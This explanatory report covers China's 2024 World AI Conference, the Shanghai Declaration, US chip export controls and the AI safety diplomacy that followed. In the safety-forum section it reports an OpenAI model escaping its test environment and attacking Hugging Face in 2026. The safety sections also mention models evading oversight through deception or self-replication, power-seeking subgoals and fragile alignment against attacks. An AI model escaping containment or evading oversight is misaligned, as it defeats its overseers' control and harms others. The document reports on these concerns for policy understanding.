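# The 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

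## AI diplomacy and chip controls before July 2024

On 4 July 2024 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. At the ceremony, the hosts released the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a non-binding text on how countries should develop artificial intelligence and keep it safe. WAIC had previously been an annual trade fair with talks, but in 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Guide to WAIC 2024*, 2024). People who follow AI policy remember the event mostly for that change, because China, which had been a guest at the AI summits that Britain and South Korea hosted over the previous eight months, now had a governance meeting of its own.

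### The trade fair

The first WAIC ran from 17 to 19 September 2018. Its seven hosts were the Shanghai city government, two national academies and four central agencies, including the planning commission and the internet regulator, according to *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), a bulletin from USITO, an American technology trade body in Beijing. President Xi Jinping sent a letter saying that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries would have to discuss them together. He Wei's *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (2018) reports that Li Qiang, then the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, read the letter aloud. Xi first attended in person in July 2026, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026).

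The conference grew quickly, according to the organisers' own figures, which state media repeat. China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) reports 72,000 guests in 2018. In 2019 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, debated with Elon Musk at the conference, which moved largely online during the pandemic in 2020. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a rush among Chinese companies to build similar chatbots, and the state news agency Xinhua (2023) counted a record of more than 400 exhibitors on 50,000 square metres of floor at the 2023 conference. In 2024 the conference covered 52,000 square metres and drew over 500 companies and more than 300,000 visitors, nearly double the previous year's number of visitors, according to Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024).

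### The chip controls

Many of those exhibitors depended on hardware that the United States had stopped selling them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and in 2022 the best ones came from Nvidia, a Californian company. At the end of August 2022, Nvidia told investors that it would need a government licence to sell its A100 and H100 processors in China. The H100 was still in development. Nvidia estimated that it might lose $400 million in sales, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), which quotes the company's filings. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, noted that Nvidia's competitor AMD faced a similar ban.

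On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, turned these company-by-company orders into a general rule. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced computing chips to China, or a wider range of goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed a licence to send anything to a Chinese factory that made logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable thresholds, with a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned. American citizens and companies also needed permission to help such factories. In the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the controls by citing military uses (weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions, autonomous systems) and the surveillance of Chinese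 citizens. One official also mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Whether the rule restricted a chip depended on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market to stay within these limits, so for about a year Chinese developers could still legally buy chips close to the best available. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange criterion and began requiring a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old computing threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Officials added the second threshold to stop anyone from evading the first by combining many smaller chips. According to the South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development*, a senior official said the change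 would halt sales of both Nvidia products.

Two other changes mattered almost as much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) sets out a licence requirement for sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so Chinese companies could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Factories outside China would need an American licence to ship chips to these entities, which made it much harder for Chinese designers to have substitutes made abroad.

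The controls denied Chinese developers new supplies of the best training chips and much of the machinery for making equivalents at home. Developers kept the chips they already owned and could still rent computing time in foreign data centres. The Bureau had so far only asked for public comment on such rentals. Whether the policy would work was unclear even to people sympathetic to it. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed to a seven-nanometre chip that the Chinese company Huawei had just revealed. It said much depended on whether China could make such chips cheaply and in volume, which nobody had yet shown.

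### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a gathering for the countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The new chip rules had come out the day before. The timing was probably a coincidence, since governments fix the dates of such forums long in advance. But the first round of controls was by then a year old, and parts of the Initiative are hard to read as anything but a reply to them. The official English text (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023) names no country, but in it China opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and "exclusive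 groups" that keep other countries from developing AI.

China bases these objections on the principle that all states, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. On that basis, it calls for sharing AI knowledge, releasing technology under open-source terms and giving developing countries a larger voice, and it supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In a separate clause on sovereignty, China says that suppliers of AI products should obey the laws of the country they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to sway public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs.

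The Initiative covers risk in less detail. China asks for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, AI that always stays under human control, and prudence in military uses, especially from major powers. The Initiative does not treat the most capable models separately, and it proposes no thresholds. Five days after Xi's speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (China's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, 2023).

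The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against attack, and translators of Chinese texts on AI choose whichever seems to fit. The official English version of the Initiative refers to "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" AI. In a later Chinese statement, the newsletter Geopolitechs translates *anquan* as "safe" in the phrase "beneficial, safe, and fair". The Initiative's reference to "ensuring social security" almost certainly concerns public safety and order, not pensions. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes its operators, a hacked server, or unrest, and the English alone does not show which.

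### Bletchley

Two weeks after Xi's speech, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which was a narrower subject than China's had been. The dangers they discussed included a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what people intend.

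Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The American and Chinese governments thereby both accepted that frontier models could do catastrophic harm. The Declaration did not bind anyone to anything specific. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes more concrete results from elsewhere in the programme. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test and research advanced models, and the United States announced one too. On the second day, "a number of countries" agreed with the leading companies that states should have a part in testing new models before release.

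All the countries present, including China, also welcomed a plan for a scientific report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would lead the writing, and an advisory panel would include representatives of the participating countries. The resulting report, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, came out in an interim version just before the next summit.

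### Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second. The hosts kept the Bletchley guest list, but according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, they invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China therefore had no part in the leaders' two texts, the Seoul Declaration and an attached Statement of Intent on AI safety science. Ten countries and the EU signed both, as the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records.

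On the second day, 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and planned to work out at what point a frontier model's risks become severe. Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that China took part in that day's talks but did not sign. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, British officials did not explain why, but described China as engaged and looked forward to more work with it. The country lists suggest some caution about reading the missing signature as a walkout, because Brazil and Ireland had also agreed to the Bletchley text and are also absent from the Seoul one (though the EU's signature covers Ireland in a sense), while Mexico and New Zealand are new. Still, China, the world's second AI power, remained outside the work on thresholds.

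China contributed to the scientific report, but it was also outside the network of safety institutes that would do the testing. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes of their own, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office would play the same role. In the Statement of Intent, the leaders pledged to link these bodies so that they could share research and testing methods. CSIS counted this as one of the Seoul summit's real achievements and described it as a growth in capacity "among advanced democratic countries".

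On the summit's first day, 16 developers accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese company among them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out the terms. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, explaining how it measures the risks of its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments and others. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, welcomed the commitments and said developers must do more to align AI with human values as the field gets closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual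 tasks.

### Geneva and New York

On 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to hold such talks when they met in California the previous November. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which had written the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

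Each government published its own summary. Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*, called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, pointed out that she did not say what misuse. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, records a "stern stance" on American restrictions and a preference for the UN as the main forum. The two sides agreed that AI carries risks as well as opportunities, but on little else. Neither summary mentions a joint project or a date for a second round. Geopolitechs saw "no agreement or material outcome", which seems fair, though the meeting itself was a step for two governments in a dispute over chips.

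The United States and China each put forward a resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a US resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, after talks with more than 120 countries, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports. China joined the co-sponsors at the last minute. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported over 140 co-sponsors, and the United States was among them. Neither resolution is binding. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the second "largely symbolic" and described the two resolutions as a contest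 over who writes the rules.

The Chinese resolution was worded so that both China and the United States could support it. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) softens the Initiative's attack on unilateral coercive measures to a concern about "actions inconsistent with international law". It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against the chip controls, but ties this to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, the American phrase from March. It encourages technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms" and omits military AI. Washington could co-sponsor it without changing its export rules. The vote was on a Monday, and Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference that Thursday.

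## Li Qiang's speech and the Shanghai Declaration

Li Qiang spoke to about 1,000 people at the opening ceremony. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the speech, lists foreign guests such as the president of Brazil's Supreme Court and the head of the UN's industrial development agency, but no foreign head of government. Li described the risks of AI as challenges of law, security, employment and ethics, the same four Xi had named in his letter to the first conference in 2018, years before ChatGPT was released.

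Li made three proposals. First, he called on countries to cooperate on innovation through joint research, cross-border data flows and "free trade in equipment", and to keep industrial and supply chains secure and stable. Second, he called for inclusive development, with an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment", help for developing countries, and cheap AI services for small businesses and the public. Third, he proposed joint governance, in which countries would coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and set up an international mechanism "with universal participation", so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable.

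The summary does not mention the United States, but several of these phrases make most sense as complaints about American policy. The equipment that Chinese companies could not buy freely in July 2024 was advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The line on supply chains is a milder version of the objection to "coercive measures" in the Global AI Governance Initiative. "Non-discriminatory" was also in the UN resolution that Washington had just co-sponsored, so American diplomats could hardly object to the word. "Universal participation" is probably a comment on the summits, since the hosts in Seoul had left China out of the leaders' session six weeks earlier.

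### The five parts of the Declaration

The English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has 19 paragraphs in five parts. The first part, on development, has seven paragraphs and calls for more research in fields such as health, farming and industry, for platforms for transferring technology, and for "fair distribution of AI infrastructure". It includes a promise to monitor AI's effect on jobs. It also calls on countries to "avoid technical barriers" and to oppose "discriminatory and exclusive data training", a phrase the declaration doesn't explain.

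The first part ends with sovereignty. Every country should have equal rights to develop and use AI and should write AI laws that suit its own conditions. Suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to and respect their "economic and social systems, religious and cultural traditions and values". This has practical consequences in China, where developers must register public chatbots with the authorities. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that the registration tests cover content that violates "core socialist values".

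The second part of the declaration covers safety, and its first sentence stresses AI safety, especially data security and privacy. That emphasis would look strange in a British or American text on AI safety, but it follows from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". The declaration calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced", and for the use of AI tools to prevent AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". It encourages each country to build "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" in light of its own conditions, together with ethics reviews and industry self-discipline. Most of the remaining clauses deal with misuse by people, including hacking, disinformation, the theft of personal data, and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.

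In its third part, the Shanghai Declaration supports a global governance mechanism with the UN "as the main channel" and a larger voice for developing countries. It also calls on countries to share their practices in testing, certifying and regulating AI, and to hold people accountable for how they use it. The last two parts are short and uncontroversial. One proposes public consultations, surveys and AI education, and the other the use of AI for environmental protection, health, schooling and the care of old people.

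### Who agreed to it

The declaration uses the phrases "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", but it does not identify who "we" are or list any signatories. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, released it. CDO Magazine's *All About Shanghai's Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) attributes it to the city government, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "the conference" had issued it. Chen also sits on the party's Politburo, and the premier was at the ceremony, so the text clearly had Beijing's approval, though the central government did not issue it in its own name.

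No other state or international organisation appears to have formally endorsed the Declaration. The most likely occasion would have been a ministerial roundtable at the conference, where, according to Concordia AI, more than 30 countries discussed "AI safety bottom lines", but nothing suggests that the ministers adopted the text. In its closing paragraph, the Declaration looks forward to "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry, which suggests that governments had not yet agreed to it.

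The Declaration also sets no specific duties or deadlines, and it creates no body to carry it out. It promises "cooperation platforms" and "mechanisms" without saying who would run them. It is better understood as the hosts' statement of what they would like other countries to agree to. CDO Magazine overstated it by calling it an agreement and a "five-point pledge", since no specific party pledged anything.

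### Compared with Bletchley and Seoul

Like the Shanghai Declaration, the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts are not binding, but they have named participants, and the ministers in Seoul set themselves a date. The table compares the Shanghai Declaration with the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as published by the Australian Government.

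| | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Severe" risks, such as real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons | No mention, apart from misuse by terrorists and criminals |
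| Loss of control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that evade human oversight through deception, manipulation or self-replication | Controllable AI under human supervision, with no account of how control might fail |
| Risk thresholds | None, only optional categories of risk | A plan to draft proposals before the summit in France | None, only testing by risk level under each country's own rules |
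| Model testing | A "particularly strong responsibility" on frontier developers, including safety testing | "Credible external evaluations", and safety institutes that share test data | National testing systems, exchange of practices, self-discipline in industry |
| Developing countries | Help with building AI capacity | Joint research and training | Technology transfer, fair distribution of infrastructure, a larger voice in governance |
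| The United Nations | Its development goals only | Its development goals, and a Security Council resolution on weapons | The "main channel" of governance |

The three texts differ most on what could go wrong with the AI itself. The Seoul ministerial statement describes what a dangerous model might do, in enough detail that a tester could look for it. The Shanghai Declaration calls for controllable AI but does not describe a loss of control or treat frontier AI as a separate category. The texts are most similar on deliberate misuse, because a government worried about terrorists using AI could cite either the Seoul or the Shanghai wording.

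The leaders' declaration in Seoul is more informative about the UN's role than the ministers' statement. The leaders listed the UN as one forum among several, alongside the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe. China belongs only to the UN and the G20.

The Shanghai language on national laws is a stronger version of something Western governments had already signed at Bletchley, where countries accepted that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The Shanghai text does differ from both summit texts on rights. They mention human rights, whereas the "equal rights" in the Shanghai text belong to countries.

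China had accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic risks eight months earlier and had not withdrawn from it, so it would be wrong to conclude that Beijing denied those risks. The hosts were more likely writing for governments with no frontier developers of their own, whose first concern is getting access to AI.

### A rival order or a complement

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees the Declaration as a complement to the summits. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) argues that China's position is "largely consistent" with the Bletchley Declaration and that the Shanghai text does not limit cooperation to "membership". In Cai's view, China reduces the fragmentation of AI governance by including countries that others left out. Cai supports Chinese policy but concedes that China had long lagged in building international mechanisms.

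In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum about the 2026 conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai after the 2024 conference, "a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies". Schaefer also saw it as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Beijing was quite open about seeking friends outside the West, and that its offer would appeal to the many countries that have no frontier developers. But Costigan doubted that China would put its promises of equality and diversity above its own political preferences, and thought Beijing would probably fail the test posed by Taiwan's effort to build its own language model.

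Some Chinese analysts also describe a rivalry. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a study by a Chinese open-source research institute that describes "two divergent paths", one led by China through WAICO and the other by the United States through export controls and small groups of allies.

Cai's reading fits the Declaration itself better. The Declaration has no members, so it excludes nobody, and a government could support both it and the Bletchley Declaration without contradiction. But Schaefer was judging an organisation with a treaty and a headquarters, which is harder to describe as a simple addition to the summits.

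### The Action Plan and WAICO

Li Qiang also opened the next conference, on 26 July 2025, where he proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Official media said the organisation's headquarters would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, a Chinese vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design the organisation.

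On the same day, the conference published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its tenth point, which is more specific about safety than anything in the Declaration, calls for timely risk assessments, shared information about threats, emergency responses, and more research on making AI systems interpretable, so that people can work out why they behave as they do. The plan also proposes that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, and it supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a governance dialogue. It still does not mention loss of control. In its *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect, because the conference had issued it instead of the central government and nobody had named an agency to carry it out,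 two weaknesses the Declaration shared.

On 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. No major Western democracy joined, but at least three of the founders, China, Brazil and Indonesia, had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

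The Center for Global AI Innovation and Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that five more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July. Membership is growing steadily, but it does not yet have the broader range that Schaefer set as a condition for taking the project seriously. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), which means many governments sent representatives without signing.

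UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Asia Times judged that his presence lent the body some international legitimacy. It also helped China address an apparent inconsistency, since Beijing had called the UN the main channel for three years and was now founding its own organisation outside it.

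### Xi Jinping on loss of control

Xi gave the keynote the next day. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, regional cooperation centres, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). These are the first offers in this series of texts that an outsider could count.

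On safety, Xi asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He wanted AI "always under human control", as the 2023 Initiative had already said. Near the end he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The earlier texts had stated control as a goal, but Xi now treated its loss as a possibility that governments should prepare for.

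Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Arcesati cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it was not clear that China's leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. The word "inherent" was one hint that Xi might have meant flaws in the models themselves. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that the speech featured the risks prominently, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as somebody else's problem while those models lagged.

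Xi did not set a threshold, require a test or say who would decide that control was being lost. On those points, Chinese leaders' public texts in 2026 were still less specific than the statement China had declined to sign in Seoul. In the same passage on risk, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar complaint about export controls.

### The later summits and the talks with Washington

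The summit series had meanwhile moved away from its original theme of safety. In Seoul, the leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety, and France called the next meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, leaving safety out of the title. Chinese institutions used that summit to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present as China's counterpart to safety institutes abroad. According to Concordia AI, a government official confirmed in July 2025 that the association had state support.

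The next summit, in New Delhi, also produced a declaration. Narrative Radar's *Nations call for trustworthy secure AI in New Delhi Declaration* compares media coverage and is rather thin evidence, but it found that Chinese outlets presented the New Delhi text as support for "sovereign AI", in which each country controls its own data, standards and infrastructure. The Shanghai drafters had asked for something close to this in 2024.

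The one clear result of talks between the United States and China before President Biden left office was his agreement with Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI resumed only in September 2026, under President Trump, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear of losing the AI race, particularly after China succeeded in signing up partners at WAIC.

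The American position was unclear. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, yet Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, a mismatch Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. That week at the Security Council, Pakistan, a WAICO founder, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents after a three-day summit in Washington.

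Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese account does not mention this, and Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how it would work.

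The chip dispute behind Li's 2024 speech had not eased. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again and moved against renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, which was still legal in 2024. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, and Chinese companies were ordering few while they tried to build their own chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

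## The safety forum and the exhibition halls

Several scientists at the conference described how people might lose control of AI, which the Shanghai Declaration did not do. At the plenary session on 4 July, three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, discussed AI's promise and dangers with Harry Shum, a former executive vice-president of Microsoft. One of them, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, said AI could magnify the existing dangers of the internet, upset society by putting people out of work, and become disruptive enough to threaten human survival. According to Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *以共商促共享 以善治促善智*, a report in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, Yao said that scientists worried more about the dangers of the internet and human survival than about jobs. Zhang (2024) reported for the Chinese outlet Hard AI that Yao spoke of AI as a new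 species that might be much more powerful than its makers.

Raj Reddy, an American AI pioneer, wanted researchers to concentrate on productivity. He asked the audience to imagine everyone working at least ten times as productively, and he saw no reason to give up development because of potential risks. The third laureate, Manuel Blum, spoke mostly about his model of a conscious machine. Yao and Reddy differed over what scientists should work on but did not contradict each other directly, since Reddy accepted that every new technology brings problems and Yao did not ask anyone to stop development.

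Other senior scientists differed over how soon the worst dangers might arrive. Sheehan (2024) recalls in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao still took the danger seriously. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors had argued that an AI able to keep improving itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

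Safety also came up in many smaller sessions. *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* (Shi, 2024) describes a forum on 4 July at which Xue Lan, head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, listed loss of control among the technical risks but warned that premature rules could hold back the industry. On the same page of Wenhui Daily, the reporter Zhang Yi counted at least ten high-level sessions on safety and governance. Zhang also repeated a claim made at the conference that less than 1% of computing power went to safety and the rest to making AI more capable. Zhang does not say who calculated this figure, so it is better evidence of concern at the conference than of how computing power was used.

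Gary Marcus, an American critic of the AI industry, told the conference by video that independent experts should test and audit AI systems before companies release them widely, as happens in aviation. He also thought large language models might have reached diminishing returns, a view that is hard to defend after two more years of rapid progress.

### Concordia AI's forum

The longest discussion of these risks took place on 5 July at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Concordia AI hosted the forum and published the fullest account of it (Concordia AI, 2024). The host had some interest in presenting its speakers as agreeing about safety, but it also put recordings of the speeches online, so readers can check its account. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, covered the conference more briefly in his August article. He had also spoken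 at the forum.

The programme had four themes: safety research, testing, guidance for policymakers and international cooperation. In the research session, Yoshua Bengio presented the interim scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. He stressed how far current technical methods fall short of reducing the risks. Bengio wanted countries to cooperate, set risk thresholds and build early-warning mechanisms, and he wanted more investment in AI that is safe by design.

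Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained that existing alignment methods are fragile when somebody deliberately attacks them. She pointed to research on steering a model by changing its internal signals while it runs. Song and three Chinese researchers then agreed in a panel discussion that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe.

The panellists had different worries about more advanced systems. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was concerned about AI that copies and improves itself. Song wanted early detection of AI agents that develop dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, during an ordinary task. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted ways to detect harmful behaviour from within the model. Some of this sounded speculative in 2024, but *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in July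 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's head of global policy, Irene Solaiman, had spoken at Concordia's forum.

Two speakers proposed how much of AI research and development should go to safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua, suggested 10%. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third, the share that Yao, Xue Lan, Bengio and others had asked of big technology companies in October 2023. Either target would need a definition of safety research, because under a term as broad as *anquan*, a company could count its content filters and firewalls towards the total without doing any work on alignment. Zhang also asked for clear red lines, meaning dangers that AI must never reach, and told CGTN (2024),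 China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, that countries would have to agree on them.

The testing session was more practical. Wei Kai, of a research institute under China's industry ministry, described gaps in what testers know about models whose abilities change quickly. His institute had built a benchmark partly to check models against red lines. Qiao Yu, of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thought researchers still understood the risks of large models poorly and needed more rigorous tools.

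Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier AI. His description of good testing practice also showed how a test can mislead. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. A test of the model alone may miss what the whole product can do. A dangerous answer adds little risk if anyone could find the same information with a web search. Meserole also wanted testers everywhere to mean the same thing by terms such as "red-teaming", the practice of trying to make a model misbehave. The panel broadly agreed that existing safety tests were insufficient and ad hoc.

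Wei argued that independent testers provide a public good, because they lower the cost of safety for the whole industry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers made a similar case in a report released at the conference, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. They wanted governments to pay for risk-assessment tools and share them widely.

In the session on guidance, Zhang Linghan, a law professor and member of the UN's advisory body on AI, called China a "leading follower". She said its rules therefore had to help the industry develop while making clear who is legally responsible for harm. The Declaration strikes a similar balance.

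### Safety in parallel

In the last session, Xue Lan and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed the US–China talks in Geneva that May. Both acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from the meeting. Cuéllar thought both countries would gain from sharing good practice on safety and testing. Xue said China was open to working with every country and wanted to be included in global discussions. Both valued meetings between experts outside official channels.

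Sheehan proposed that such contacts pursue "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". He argued that national leaders might not be able to agree on AI safety soon, so technical and policy experts from the two countries should compare their methods first, and leaders could build on that work later.

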